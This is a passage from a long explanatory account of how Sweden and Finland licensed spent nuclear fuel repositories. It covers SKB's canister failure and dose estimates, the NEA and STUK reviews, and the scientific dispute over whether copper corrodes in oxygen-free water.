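1. **The clay erodes.** In the central case, about 19 of the 6,000 holes lose enough clay within a million years for water to flow past the canister. Suppose that this happens here after 200,000 years.
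2. **The water reaches some of the copper.** SKB's usual assumption exposes a band of about 0.6 square metres. SKB counts on 47 millimetres of copper, slightly less than the nominal 5 centimetres. The exposed copper weighs about 250 kilograms.
3. **Sulphide attacks the copper.** Suppose that 50 litres of water a year flow through the hole, with the highest sulphide concentration measured at Forsmark. The water brings about 0.2 grams of sulphide a year. SKB assumes that all of it reacts at once, which removes about 0.76 grams of copper.
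4. **The copper wears through.** At that rate the 250 kilograms last about 330,000 years, or 350,000 if the copper is a full 5 centimetres thick. The canister starts to leak about 530,000 years after closure.
5. **People receive a dose.** The fuel dissolves over millions of years, and some of its radioactive atoms travel up to the surface. SKB assumes that the people living there eat only contaminated food and take half their drinking water from a contaminated well. In the central case, the average dose peaks at 0.18 microsieverts a year. An average of 0.12 failed canisters produces that dose, so one canister that has certainly failed corresponds to about 1.5 microsieverts.
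6. **The dose becomes a risk.** Multiplying 1.5 microsieverts by 0.073 per sievert gives a yearly risk of about 0.11 in a million, a ninth of the Swedish limit. Allowing for the small chance of any failure, the figure for the whole repository is about 0.013 in a million.

With the average sulphide concentration, the copper in this hole would last about 8 million years. SKB also tested an extreme case in which erosion stops after exposing only a narrow strip of the canister. This makes the exposed area about five times smaller, and with the highest sulphide concentration the copper would last only about 66,000 years. SKB thought this case unrealistic because erosion would have to continue for a very long time and then stop abruptly just after exposing the strip.

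By this rough conversion, about nine failed canisters in holes like this one would reach the Swedish risk limit. Most holes are much drier. SKB also calculated that if all 6,000 canisters had a large opening from the start but the clay and rock worked as intended, the dose after a million years would be only about three times the limit.

The canisters that fail by corrosion therefore do far more harm than an average canister would if it failed. In a wet hole, the same flow that removes the clay also speeds up corrosion of the copper and carries away the radionuclides that escape. The barriers there provide little backup for one another, and SKB acknowledges that safety depends largely on how slowly the fuel dissolves.

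### The results against the limit

The Swedish limit applies strictly only for about the first 100,000 years.

| Cause of failure | Average failures in a million years | Risk at 100,000 years | Risk at a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, central case | 0.12 | None | About 1/75 of the limit |
| Corrosion, most pessimistic cases | Up to 1.2 | About 1/100 of the limit | About 1/10 of the limit |
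| Earthquake | 0.078 | About 1/1,000 of the limit | About 1/100 of the limit |

SKB then added the worst corrosion case to the worst earthquake case, in which erosion also removes the clay from the damaged hole. The total stayed about ten times below the limit for the whole million years. In the central corrosion case, releases from the rock were about 1,000 times below the Finnish limits, which SKB used as an additional check.

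This total excludes the risk from people drilling into the repository. SKB calculated the consequences of drilling separately, including those for the drillers, because the regulators had asked for them in their review of SR-Can. If a crew drilled through a canister and brought up fuel, the radiation around the borehole could be quite strong, but after about 5,000 years it would be weaker than natural background. Anyone who later farmed the contaminated soil could receive a very high dose, though SKB made several pessimistic simplifications in that calculation.

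SKB also found that the risk could exceed the limit during the next ice age if people abandoned the repository without filling all the tunnels. SKB's favourable result therefore assumes that all the tunnels will be filled.

### What the government asked the NEA to judge

The terms of reference contained eleven questions about whether SR-Site was sufficient and credible for the licensing decision. The questions included whether the safety conclusions were traceable, whether SKB's methods matched the best in other countries, whether anything was missing, whether SKB had clear plans for the remaining problems, and whether it could build the repository it had assumed.

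The team had ten specialists, including one from the NEA, and an observer. The NEA looked for people who were independent of SKB and Posiva, some with knowledge of crystalline rock, spent fuel, copper and bentonite, and others with experience of regulation and public involvement.

The team met for three days in Stockholm in May 2011, where SSM explained the Swedish rules and SKB presented its application. Over the next few months, the team sent SKB three rounds of written questions through SSM, and SKB answered in writing. From 12 to 16 December, the team questioned SKB's staff at hearings observed by SSM's staff and consultants, and at the end of the week it publicly presented its impressions to SSM. After SKB and SSM had checked the draft for factual errors, the NEA issued the final report in June 2012.

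### The verdict and the list of further work

The reviewers concluded that SR-Site was "sufficient and credible for the licensing decision at hand". They thought its arguments were generally sound and found no major omissions. They considered SKB a leader in some fields, such as how microbes affect a repository and how spent fuel dissolves. They praised SKB for calculating what would happen if whole barriers were missing, which showed how much each barrier contributes.

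The words "at hand" are an important part of the verdict, because the NEA team expected SKB to bring better evidence to the later licensing steps. It recommended that SKB:

- study the traces of past earthquakes, to improve its estimates of how often large ones occur;
- collect more data on how the groundwater changes over long periods, because dilute meltwater could have serious effects;
- learn more about how the clay erodes and how the commercially available bentonites differ;
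- settle whether copper can corrode in water without oxygen;
- show how sensitive its results are to the fracture model and to sulphide;
- explain how the results would change if it used its best estimates in place of pessimistic ones;
- raise the canister's stated design load to reflect the strength it had already shown;
- add a chapter on quality assurance and improve its control of documents and data;
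- explain how it would keep enough competent staff, money and knowledge until closure.

The recommendation on best estimates matters because, if engineers choose a pessimistic value for every uncertain quantity, the result no longer describes how the repository will probably behave, although a favourable result is more convincing. It may also be harder to see which quantities matter. In SKB's sulphide calculations, for example, the expected number of failures is 0.12 if each hole keeps its initial concentration for a million years, and zero if each hole has the average concentration. SKB wrote that the real risk could lie anywhere between its upper bound and zero.

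The NEA team was reasonable to leave the erosion question for a later step, because SKB's calculation without any protective clay covers the worst case. Postponing the copper question was harder to justify. The team warned that SKB's calculations might not apply if copper reacted in ways that SKB had not included, and that this could raise new doubts about how long the canister lasts. Environmental groups made the same question central to their case against the licence. The team had also pointed out that this was the last step with broad public involvement, so leaving the question open meant that the public might have to decide before anyone had answered it.

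The NEA's reviewers considered SKB's control of documents and data below the norm in some other national programmes, and warned that it could lead to copying errors and the use of outdated data. The regulators had made a similar complaint in 2008. In October 2011, during the review, SKB issued corrections to 16 pages of SR-Site's third volume, but these did not include the pages giving the average numbers of failed canisters.

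### What ten outsiders could add

The NEA made the review independent of SKB where it could. No one on the team had helped develop the method, and SKB could not negotiate the wording of the findings. The team also looked at more than compliance with the Swedish rules. A regulator applying the risk limit might not think to ask whether SKB would still have qualified staff and enough money decades later.

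The review was probably most useful for its comparison with other countries. Swedish officials could see that SKB's documents were untidy, but were less able to judge whether this was normal for a project of this size. The reviewers knew that some other programmes did better.

The NEA acknowledges the main limitation of its review, which is that the team did not check SKB's calculations or individual values in detail. The reviewers relied on their knowledge of the field and applied it mostly to SKB's own reports and answers to questions. They therefore did not verify the figure of 0.12 failed canisters.

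SSM, whose review lasted until January 2018, had more time and people for such checks than the NEA's ten reviewers, who had about a year. *Independent Modelling of Engineered Barrier Evolution and Coupled THMC* (Benbow, Metcalfe and Burrow, 2015), from one of SSM's later assignments, deals with SKB's canister corrosion calculations. The government could have asked the NEA's team to rebuild one important result in the same way, but with ten people the team would have had to review fewer subjects.

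The reviewers also came from the same professional world as the people they were reviewing. The NEA's mission includes helping its member countries develop a safe and economical use of nuclear energy. Its conflict-of-interest rule covered work on the safety case or the disposal method for SKB or Posiva, which share the KBS-3 design, but not work on burying waste in other countries. When the NEA listed the expertise it wanted, it did not ask for anyone sceptical of geological disposal.

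It would have been hard to find ten people who understood bentonite, copper and fractured granite but had no connection with nuclear waste. Nuclear waste specialists are well placed to notice if SKB is falling behind its counterparts abroad, but less likely to notice an assumption that their whole field shares. The team found SKB's choice of method convincing partly because it fitted an internationally accepted strategy of deep disposal, a reason that a critic of that strategy would not accept.

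The NEA's review of SR 97 had also supported moving to the next step. SKB may have deserved both favourable conclusions, but a competent company with a large research programme will usually pass a review that covers only one step. The Swedish government therefore learned more from the list of further work than from the favourable conclusion.

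## Finland's 2015 construction licence

Posiva applied for a construction licence on 28 December 2012, six months after the NEA published its review of SR-Site. It asked to bury spent fuel containing up to 9,000 tonnes of uranium at Olkiluoto, and supported the application with a safety case called TURVA-2012. In February 2015 STUK advised the government that Posiva could build the repository safely. STUK also gave Posiva a long list of work to finish before applying for an operating licence.

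### TURVA-2012

TURVA-2012 consists of more than a dozen linked reports. The synthesis, which draws the argument together, is 277 pages long, according to *TURVA-2012(フィンランド)*, a list compiled by RWMC, a Japanese nuclear waste research centre. Other reports cover the site, what each barrier must achieve, how Posiva would make the barriers, whether they would keep working, and how much radioactive material might escape.

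Posiva also collected evidence that it could not put into a calculation. The complementary considerations volume of its *Safety case for the disposal of spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto* draws on observations at the site and on natural and man-made analogues of the repository's components. STUK accepted that such evidence makes the safety case more reliable, but not that it can reduce the uncertainties in the numbers.

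In the base scenario, one or a few canisters have a manufacturing defect from the start and every other barrier works as intended. The variant scenarios add other deviations that could lead to a release. The disturbance scenarios cover unlikely events, such as a rock movement that breaks a canister or people drilling into one.

SKB had left canisters with initial holes out of its risk figure. Posiva's choice to include them in its expected scenarios was more demanding, because intact canisters would have released nothing and the Finnish limits for those scenarios are not adjusted for probability.

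Posiva calculated that doses in the first 10,000 years would be well below the limit of 0.1 millisievert a year in both the base and variant scenarios. The table gives its results for later releases and for canisters broken by rock movements.

| Case | Result against the Finnish limit |
|---|---|
| Base and variant scenarios, after 10,000 years | Releases about 10,000 times below |
| Barriers work less well than intended, after 10,000 years | Releases about 1,000 times below |
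| The iron insert corrodes fast and the canister stops holding back releases after 15,000 years | Releases about 10 times below |
| Rock movement breaks a canister after 40,000 or 155,000 years | Releases about 10 times below |
| Rock movement breaks a canister after 200 years | Dose of about 3 millisieverts a year, 30 times above; below the limit once weighted by probability |

If releases grow in proportion to the number of leaking canisters, a thousand canisters like the one in the base scenario would still release only about a tenth of the limits. That holds only if the clay and rock work as Posiva assumed.

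The margins for the later rock movements depend on the averaging period. Posiva averaged those releases over 1,000 years, as STUK's guide then allowed, but the 2018 guide allows averaging over only 100 years. If most of a release came within a century, no margin would remain under the newer rule.

Posiva also calculated the dose to a drilling crew that hit a canister. Using a probability of one in ten million, it estimated an expected dose of about 0.003 millisievert a year for the most exposed workers. If the probability is a simple multiplier, those workers would receive about 30 sieverts if they did hit a canister, which is fatal if received quickly. STUK's guide assumed that drilling could happen from 200 years after closure, but Posiva began its analysis at 1,000 years, when the fuel is less radioactive. STUK noticed this difference but asked for nothing more, because it accepted that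 such an accident was very unlikely.

### What STUK and its experts found

STUK commissioned independent calculations of Posiva's cases, and the results did not differ significantly from Posiva's. STUK found that the scientific quality of the data and analyses was largely high enough for this stage, and thought the rock was very likely to meet Posiva's requirements by a large margin.

STUK's main criticisms concerned how Posiva had decided what to calculate. Posiva had assigned safety functions and performance targets to every barrier, but most of the targets had no measurable criterion, so STUK found it hard to judge whether they were sufficiently justified. Posiva had also not shown that it had searched systematically for ways the repository could go wrong. STUK wanted it to examine more closely what would happen if barriers missed their targets, and to look further at defects in barriers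 other than the canister. SKI and SSI had made much the same criticism of SR 97 in 2001.

These criticisms somewhat weaken the confidence that the safety margins provide. A calculated release 10,000 times below the limit leaves room for large errors in the models, but it does not protect against a harmful scenario that nobody thought to analyse.

STUK also found inconsistent data in documents that Posiva had compiled at different times, and told Posiva to fix the data earlier next time. The Advisory Committee on Nuclear Safety, which gave STUK a second opinion, agreed with STUK's conclusions. It added that the safety case did not explain how Posiva had selected the safety functions.

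STUK's outside geoscientists, Chapman, Bath and colleagues (2015), praised the site work in *The disposal site and underground construction* and found no problem serious enough to prevent a positive appraisal. Three of the four, Chapman, Bath and Geier, had also worked on INSITE, the Swedish regulator's advisory group, so the two countries relied partly on the same people. They nevertheless called Posiva's use of the words "low" and "limited" in its requirements "unaccountable and not acceptable for regulatory purposes". SKB had used "limited" in the same way in SR-Can.

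The reviewers also questioned the flow log, an instrument that Posiva lowered into boreholes to measure the water coming in. Posiva used its readings to calibrate its model of the fractures, but the reviewers did not yet regard it as a fully qualified instrument. Its main users were Posiva and SKB, so errors in its readings could affect both programmes.

Another concern was a long warm period. In SR-Can, SKB had found that 50,000 more years of temperate climate would be good for its repository. Chapman and colleagues pointed out, however, that at Olkiluoto rainwater could gradually replace the salty groundwater during such a period, and meltwater from a later ice sheet could dilute it further. Dilute water can erode the clay. Posiva reported that such conditions could cause large numbers of canisters to fail, depending on how far salt diffusing from the surrounding rock into the fractures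 can offset the dilution. STUK thought Posiva's forecast of dilution over 50,000 years was too pessimistic because it ignored reactions between the water and the rock, but still told Posiva to improve the analysis.

### The open matters

STUK set deadlines before or during construction for some of the work and left the rest until Posiva applied for the operating licence. The list below gives the most important items by subject.

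| Subject | What Posiva still had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Complete the detailed design of the plant's systems | Before building the structures and making the components |
| Design | Give every performance target a measurable criterion, and link the targets to the safety functions and design requirements | Operating licence application |
| Design | Plan the cavern for low- and intermediate-level waste, and estimate how it and the spent fuel would affect each other | Before digging the cavern |
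| Manufacture | Finish developing ways to make and inspect the canister and, above all, the clay parts | Before production |
| Manufacture | Show that it could install the canister, buffer and backfill accurately enough | Before digging the deposition tunnels |
| Site | Reduce the uncertainty about stress in the rock | Before building the disposal facilities |
| Site | Prove that its classification system finds suitable rock | In the first deposition tunnels |
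| Site | Compare its groundwater model with measurements from real tunnels | During construction |
| Long-term behaviour | Provide better evidence on copper corrosion, the copper's mechanical durability, and the stability of the buffer and backfill | Operating licence application |
| Long-term behaviour | Study a wider range of future climates | Operating licence application |
| Long-term behaviour | Choose scenarios more systematically | Operating licence application |
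| Long-term behaviour | Examine how a canister might change shape, and what a nuclear chain reaction inside it would do | Operating licence application |

Posiva could not rule out a chain reaction in its analyses, partly because it used extremely pessimistic assumptions about the canister's future shape. STUK thought a chain reaction highly unlikely.

Posiva had made canister parts that met its preliminary requirements, but it had not yet made a full-size block of buffer clay by its chosen method, which presses the clay equally from all sides.

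### "Can be constructed to be safe"

Under the 1987 Act, the government could grant a construction licence only if the decision in principle was still valid and the applicant met a list of conditions. STUK assessed the conditions within its field, including whether the plans met the safety requirements, whether the site was suitable and whether Posiva had enough expertise. The Act also requires the use of nuclear energy to be safe. Since the facility had not yet been built, STUK could not certify that it was safe, and concluded instead that it "can be constructed to be safe".

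A 2008 government decree required Posiva to submit a safety case with its construction licence application, update it for the operating licence application, and update it again before closing the repository. STUK therefore assessed whether each part of TURVA-2012 was sufficient for the construction licence stage, with the remaining proof due in the later updates.

STUK gave a favourable opinion because the calculated doses and releases were below the limits and more than a decade of further study had found nothing unfavourable about the site. Posiva had also submitted a development programme that covered the weaknesses STUK had identified, and STUK could stop the work at several points if Posiva did not deal with them. The licensing steps were another reason, since Posiva could not put any spent fuel underground before it had an operating licence, so an unanswered question about copper could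 not expose anyone to radiation in the meantime.

This reasoning is strongest for the rock. Posiva could test its classification system and groundwater model properly only by digging more tunnels, so demanding the results first would have blocked the project permanently. The reasoning is weaker for the performance targets, because Posiva could have written measurable criteria for them without digging, and STUK could reasonably have asked for those criteria before giving its opinion.

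Copper was the riskiest matter to postpone. Laboratory research on corrosion takes years but does not need a repository, and a bad result after Posiva had built the plant would undermine the whole design. STUK was relying on its existing evidence being broadly right. In the summary of its separate review of the safety case, STUK (2015) concluded that the results demonstrated that the closed facility would be safe for people and other living things, but it also asked Posiva to reduce the uncertainties about how the barriers perform. The more cautious wording of STUK's statement fits the evidence better.

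### The government's decision

When parliament ratified the decision in principle in 2001, it asked the government to report on new research and technical progress before granting a construction licence. Parliament received and debated the report in 2015 (Finnish Parliament, *PTK 62/2015 vp*, 2015). It had no further vote on the licence.

The government granted the licence on 12 November 2015. It allowed 6,500 tonnes of uranium instead of the 9,000 that Posiva had requested. The 6,500 tonnes combined the 4,000 approved in 2000 and the 2,500 added in 2002, so the licence left out the fuel from Olkiluoto 4, a reactor that TVO had planned. STUK had already confirmed that its assessment would remain valid for the smaller amount.

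According to World Nuclear News' *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository* (2015), Posiva had to include analyses of the environmental effects, the retrievability of the fuel, the risks of transport and any changes to the project in its operating licence application. None of these deals directly with copper, clay or the choice of scenarios. The government left those questions to STUK, which set out its requirements in a separate decision addressed to Posiva. Posiva expected to start building the repository in late 2016 and begin operations in 2023, but it did not receive its operating licence until 2026.

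### Why Sweden took longer

SKB applied 21 months before Posiva but received its government licence more than six years after Posiva. But the two licences are not equivalent, because the countries make the same decisions in a different order.

| Decision | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| The host municipality gives its binding answer | January 2000 | October 2020 |
| The government accepts the method and site | December 2000 | January 2022 |
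| The regulator gives its opinion on the full application | February 2015, after just over two years | January 2018, after nearly seven years |
| The company may build at repository depth | November 2015, subject to STUK's checks | Not yet in July 2026 |

In its 2011 application, SKB asked Sweden to settle the method, the site and local consent at once. Finland had settled them by 2001 on much less evidence. Finland granted a construction licence sixteen and a half years after Posiva's first application in May 1999. By July 2026, a little over fifteen years after its own application, SKB was still waiting for permission to tunnel. The comparison still favours Finland, because Posiva used much of its sixteen and a half years to dig and study ONKALO, whereas SKB had investigated its site before it applied.

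The order of decisions explains the four years between SSM's favourable opinion and the Swedish government's licence. In that time the government had to deal with the court's request for more evidence on the canister, and Östhammar had to vote. Finland had obtained Eurajoki's consent long before it granted the construction licence, which did not depend on a court's opinion about copper.

Early preparation explains only part of the difference in speed between the two regulators. STUK had been reading drafts of Posiva's safety case for about eleven years when Posiva applied, and it had supervised the digging of ONKALO. SSM and its predecessors had also prepared, but SSM spent 21 months deciding whether SKB's application was good enough to review in depth, and it asked SKB for new research on the canister. STUK wanted more evidence on the same subject but let Posiva provide it with the next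 application. Finland was therefore faster at least partly because STUK accepted an open question that SSM pressed SKB to answer during its review.

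## The dispute over copper corrosion and the critics paid by the state, 2007 to 2022

Swedish scientists had been divided since 2007 over the copper question that STUK put off until the operating licence. SKB's corrosion calculations rest on the textbook view that copper does not react with water itself. On that view, the main threat is sulphide, and only in the few holes that lose their clay. Researchers at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, claimed that water alone corrodes copper. Every canister hole will eventually contain water, so if the researchers were right, the problem would affect all 6,000 canisters.

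### Hydrogen from copper in pure water

A metal that corrodes in water without oxygen gas takes oxygen atoms from the water molecules and releases hydrogen. According to standard chemical data, copper stops reacting this way when the hydrogen around it is still billions of times scarcer than in ordinary air, so in practice it does not react at all. Gunnar Hultquist of KTH reported in 1986 that copper in water gave off hydrogen, but humidity disturbed his probe, so the result was open to question.

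Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark used better equipment for the 2007 experiment they reported in *Corrosion of Copper by Water*. They put polished copper foil in 90 millilitres of deionised water inside a sealed steel vessel. A thin sheet of palladium separated the vessel from an empty chamber with its own pressure gauge. Only hydrogen can pass through palladium, so any pressure in the chamber had to come from hydrogen.

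The copper used up the leftover oxygen in about 1,280 hours, and hydrogen appeared soon afterwards. At 73 °C the hydrogen pressure levelled off at about 1 millibar, some 2,000 times the pressure of hydrogen in air. The same vessel without copper produced no hydrogen. The foil gained 1.5 milligrams. The oxygen in the vessel could account for only 0.8 milligrams of this, so the researchers concluded that the rest came from the water.

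In a second set-up, at room temperature, a pump continuously removed the hydrogen. After about 7,000 hours, each square centimetre of copper was releasing 0.37 billionths of a gram of hydrogen an hour. The researchers converted this to a corrosion rate of less than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) a year. The rate is about 0.23 micrometres a year if each copper atom that reacts releases one hydrogen atom.

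At that rate, 5 centimetres of copper would last about 220,000 years. The canisters would survive the period in which the Swedish risk limit applies strictly, but all of them would leak well before a million years. The rate is far higher than SKB had calculated for copper behind intact clay, and it would ruin SKB's argument about the canister. The clay and rock would still slow the release of radioactive material, so the repository would not be useless.

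Hultquist, Szakálos and colleagues went much further in the next paper, *Water Corrodes Copper* (2009). They plotted corrosion depth against time for copper that had been in water for 20 hours, seven weeks, 15 years and 333 years. They then drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 100,000 years, which gave a corrosion depth of at least 1 metre. The oldest samples were coins from the warship Vasa, which sank outside Stockholm in 1628 and was raised in 1961.

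That line is a poor basis for a forecast. The 20-hour point comes from a copper-gold alloy, which the authors expected to lose copper faster at first than pure copper would. The coins had lain in mud at about 5 °C, so the authors used a factor of 3.5 to convert their corrosion to room temperature. Some coins had gained weight, while others had lost it. The 15-year samples were copper rods in which oxygen had penetrated at most 35 micrometres. At a constant rate, that would come to about 23 centimetres in 100,000 years. The forecast reaches a metre only if corrosion speeds up with time, which the authors thought hydrogen in the copper would cause.

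### Attempts to repeat the result

SSM had the claim reviewed, and *A review of evidence for corrosion of copper by water* (2009) recommended an independent experiment. SSM then published one. *Evolution of hydrogen by copper in ultrapure water without dissolved oxygen* (2011) reports that copper in oxygen-free water again gave off hydrogen, while a platinum foil of the same area gave off no gas. The experimenters considered corrosion of the copper the most obvious explanation.

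Two laboratories had detected the hydrogen, but SKB disputed what it meant. In *On the formation of hydrogen gas on copper in anoxic water*, Johansson, Lilja and Brinck (2011) argued that copper cannot form any of its known compounds under these conditions, and proposed that reactions on the metal's surface produced the gas. Johansson and Lilja both wrote corrosion reports for SKB.

A reaction confined to the surface should run out. By a rough count, a square centimetre of copper has about 1.6 million billion atoms in its outermost layer. At the rate measured in 2007, it would release that many hydrogen atoms in about seven hours, yet the release was still going on after 7,000 hours. This counts against a surface reaction as the whole explanation, unless the pump was recording hydrogen from somewhere else. The researchers report a run without copper for the steel vessel but not for the pumped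 set-up, so their rate is less certain than their finding that hydrogen appears.

SKB also argued, in a critical review of the literature, that the mechanism was unproven and, even if it existed, would stop too quickly to matter underground. The KTH researchers agreed that hydrogen can stop the reaction, and Hultquist and colleagues found that a hydrogen pressure of about 1 millibar was enough at 45 °C. But they expected hydrogen in the real world to leak away and combine with oxygen elsewhere, so the copper would keep corroding.

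The disagreement that matters for safety is about how fast hydrogen can escape through clay and rock, which experiments with pure water in a glass container cannot measure. SSM later published a further study by Hultquist's group in its own series, *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without molecular oxygen* (Hultquist, Graham and colleagues, 2013).

### Who the critics were and who paid them

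Hultquist and colleagues state that they did their 2009 work without any grant. MKG and Milkas, the environmental groups that took the claim into the licensing process, did receive public money. From the mid-2000s they had grants from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which also supported the municipalities' information work. Reactor owners have to pay into the fund, so in effect the state made the industry pay for some of its own critics. The grants gave the groups no legal power to demand SKB's documents, so MKG had to ask SSM to obtain documents for it.

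The government had its own advisory body, the National Council for Nuclear Waste, formerly KASAM. Its members, researchers from several disciplines, commented on SKB's Fud programmes and published reports on the state of knowledge. The Council had long complained that SKB relied too much on the canister and clay, and the copper dispute strengthened that complaint.

### One application, two answers

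The Land and Environment Court at Nacka held its main hearing on SKB's application in the autumn of 2017, and several of SSM's specialists took part. On 23 January 2018 the court and SSM sent the government their opinions. SSM's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel* records that the authority endorsed the application. The court would accept the repository only if SKB supplied more evidence on how long the copper canister would last.

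The court was satisfied with most of the rest, including the site, the rock, the buffer, the environmental impact statement and the plant in Oskarshamn. It also wanted a decision on who would be responsible for the repository after closure, as the municipality had asked. SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* reports that Östhammar's council then cancelled a referendum planned for that March.

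The court wanted to know more about five things, which SSM later listed in SSM's *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat* (2021):

- corrosion of copper by oxygen-free water, which was the KTH claim;
- pitting, where sulphide eats small deep holes in the copper instead of thinning it evenly;
- stress corrosion cracking, where sulphide and mechanical strain together open cracks;
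- hydrogen embrittlement, where hydrogen enters the metal and makes it less able to stretch;
- the effect of radiation from the fuel on pitting, cracking and embrittlement.

The court also asked how the "sauna effect" might influence the pitting and the cracking. In a dry hole, heat from the fuel may turn incoming groundwater to steam, leaving its salts near the canister.

SSM and the court had read much the same evidence, and SKB attributes their different conclusions partly to the law. Under the Nuclear Activities Act, SSM would see an updated safety analysis before each later step and could refuse then. The court applied the Environmental Code and had to answer yes or no on the documents before it. This is convincing as a partial explanation, because SSM had concluded only that SKB had the potential to meet its requirements, and a court with one chance to decide has good reason to ask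 for more.

SSM's approval left the copper question partly open, which was easy to miss in the news of a clear "yes". SKB admitted that it had not fully answered the court's questions. It said it had always planned to produce the material for its preliminary safety analysis and would now do the work sooner.

### SKB's supplement and SSM's second view

In June 2018 the government gave SKB the chance to add to its application, and SKB delivered its report in the spring of 2019. SSM had outside experts review it. According to SSM (2019), their assignments covered canister corrosion and an independent dose calculation.

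On 30 September 2019 SSM told the government that SKB had answered the court's questions satisfactorily. SSM thought the five processes would have only a small effect on the repository as a whole. It agreed with the court that the canister was very important, but it judged the canister together with the clay and the rock, and found that the whole system met the risk limit with a considerable margin.

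The court had asked how long the copper would last, but SSM's reassurance depends in part on a slightly different question, what would happen if the copper did not last. SSM's question is the better one for public safety, but answering it was less likely to satisfy people who had heard for decades that the canister would keep the fuel enclosed.

### Twenty years in the clay at Äspö

SKB had meanwhile dug up copper that had spent 20 years underground in its long-term clay test at Äspö, known as LOT. SKB installed the test's seven packages between 1996 and 1999. Each was a copper pipe 4.7 metres long with a heater inside and 38 bentonite rings stacked around it. Four small copper plates of known weight sat inside the clay. SKB designed the test to study clay, but it was also among the longest exposures of copper to anything like repository conditions.

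The critics had already affected how SSM treated LOT. SSM's *Quality assurance review of SKB's copper corrosion experiments* (2010) explains that SSM had SKB's copper tests checked because independent researchers had questioned the company's understanding of corrosion without oxygen.

SKB originally planned to retrieve packages S2 and A3 after five years but left them in place until autumn 2019. MKG suspected that SKB did not want to see the results. The consultants' final report to SSM (2021) notes that SKB's documents from 1999 already mentioned a possible 20-year run, and links the extension to licensing delays.

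In *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests*, Johansson, Svensson and colleagues (2020) weighed the small plates and estimated the loss from the pipes by measuring copper in the clay around them. They also compared the results with those from packages SKB had retrieved earlier.

| Package | Years underground | Copper lost from the small plates (micrometres) | Copper lost from the hottest part of the pipe (micrometres) |
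|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and A0 | 1.4 and 1.9 | 3.7–4.8 | |
| A2 | 6 | 1.5–2.5 | up to 9.6 |
| S2 (up to 90 °C) | 20 | 0.6–1.3, both packages | 3.9–4.8 |
| A3 (up to at least 120 °C) | 20 | 0.6–1.3, both packages | 8.9–13.8 |

SKB attributed the corrosion to trapped air. Each package held about 70 litres of air, enough to corrode away 13 micrometres of copper if the loss were spread over the whole pipe. SKB estimated that the pipes had lost an average of only 1.5 micrometres in S2 and 5 in A3. On this account, most of the corrosion took place early, and it almost stopped when the oxygen ran out.

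MKG and two KTH researchers, Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf, interpreted the same copper differently. They argued that bacteria use up oxygen in groundwater within days, as an earlier SKB experiment had shown, so nearly all the corrosion must have happened without oxygen. MKG added that water had filled the gap between rock and clay early on, which would leave only the air inside the clay as a source of oxygen. By SKB's own figures, that air could account for less than 4 micrometres of corrosion, not the 5 in A3.

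The critics also said the compounds on the copper were inconclusive, because they can form with or without oxygen. MKG asked why A3 had lost more copper after 20 years than A2 had after six, if both had started with the same amount of air. One possible explanation in SKB's report is that the clay in A3 took longer to swell shut around the hottest part of the pipe.

KTH (2021), the researchers' second letter to SSM, calls the corrosion rate "catastrophic with respect to the KBS-3 model". Milkas told SSM that canisters might leak after 100 years.

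Even if the worst figure in the table, 13.8 micrometres, built up evenly over 20 years at 120 °C, a 5-centimetre shell would last about 70,000 years at that rate. That is too short for SKB's purposes but far longer than 100 years.

The plates that spent 20 years in the clay lost less copper than those that spent one or two, which is even harder to reconcile with steady corrosion by water. The comparison is rough because conditions differed between the packages, but it favours SKB's position.

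The critics' strongest point was that SKB had not closely examined some of the copper. SKB published no cross-sections of the hottest parts of the pipes or of the plates welded to their lower ends. The KTH researchers expected corrosion 0.5 to 1 millimetre deep on those bottom plates. A pit that grew by a millimetre every 20 years would go through a canister in about 1,000 years. Nobody had shown that such pits existed, but cutting the metal to check would have been a small job compared with the rest of the project.

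### How SSM judged the LOT results

SSM began a quality review in September 2020, with help from the British consultancy Galson Sciences. SSM met MKG, the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and the two researchers. It received seven letters about the experiment from MKG, Milkas and the researchers, and a complaint from MKG about the review itself. SKB let SSM's staff read a few internal documents but not take them away, saying they contained commercially sensitive information. MKG objected that nobody could check the quality of the work under those conditions.

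Galson conceded much to the critics. Nobody had measured oxygen in the clay during the test or examined the copper thoroughly at the start, so nobody could say for certain when the oxygen ran out. Some corrosion could have happened without either oxygen or sulphide. But Galson found nothing in the experiment to show that SKB's explanation was wrong, and thought that sulphide would do far more damage in the long run than any such corrosion.

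In March 2021 SSM called the LOT results reliable and of high quality. It pointed out that the corrosion was about as extensive as in packages that had spent much less time underground, as established chemistry would predict. SSM also said that LOT added no explicit information on the court's five questions, because it was not designed to address them. For example, it had no radiation source, and its pipes were made of a different grade of copper from the canisters.

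MKG's *The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) approves unscientific LOT experiment copper corrosion* accuses the regulator of ignoring the missing analysis of the most corroded parts.

Östhammar's council voted to accept the repository in October 2020, one month after SKB published the LOT results and five months before SSM judged them. The council could rely on SSM's opinions from 2018 and 2019, but on the LOT results it had only SKB's account and the critics' reply.

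### The government's decision

In August 2021 the government decided separately on one part of SKB's application, a request to keep more fuel in the interim store at Oskarshamn. SSM had seen no legal obstacle to splitting the application, but had warned that doing so could make the whole harder for society to accept.

In September the government consulted SSM and others again. It asked whether two new studies of the canister's copper and iron affected the decision, and whether SKB should report more from LOT. SSM answered on 15 October that it had already examined the matters the studies dealt with and saw no reason to demand more reporting.

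The government granted the licence on 27 January 2022, on condition that SSM continue to review the project step by step before routine operation. It also approved the repository under the Environmental Code, so the court only had to set conditions. SSM and the government therefore decided whether the new copper evidence was good enough, without a second opinion from the court.

### How much the critics changed

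The critics led the authorities to examine copper corrosion more closely. Looking back on the review, SSM specialists Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023) write that the main concerns from the court hearings, the national consultations and the government all centred on the canister. The KTH claim led SSM to publish an independent experiment and became the first of the court's five questions. SKB had to produce its supplement on the canister before the government's decision instead of after it.

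University researchers deserve most of the credit for the science, and the state did not pay them for the 2009 work at least. The grants allowed the environmental groups to keep asking questions for more than a decade, which few volunteers could have done and no municipality had the same reason to do. MKG alone wrote to SSM five times during the LOT review, with detailed questions about air gaps, bacteria and missing photographs.

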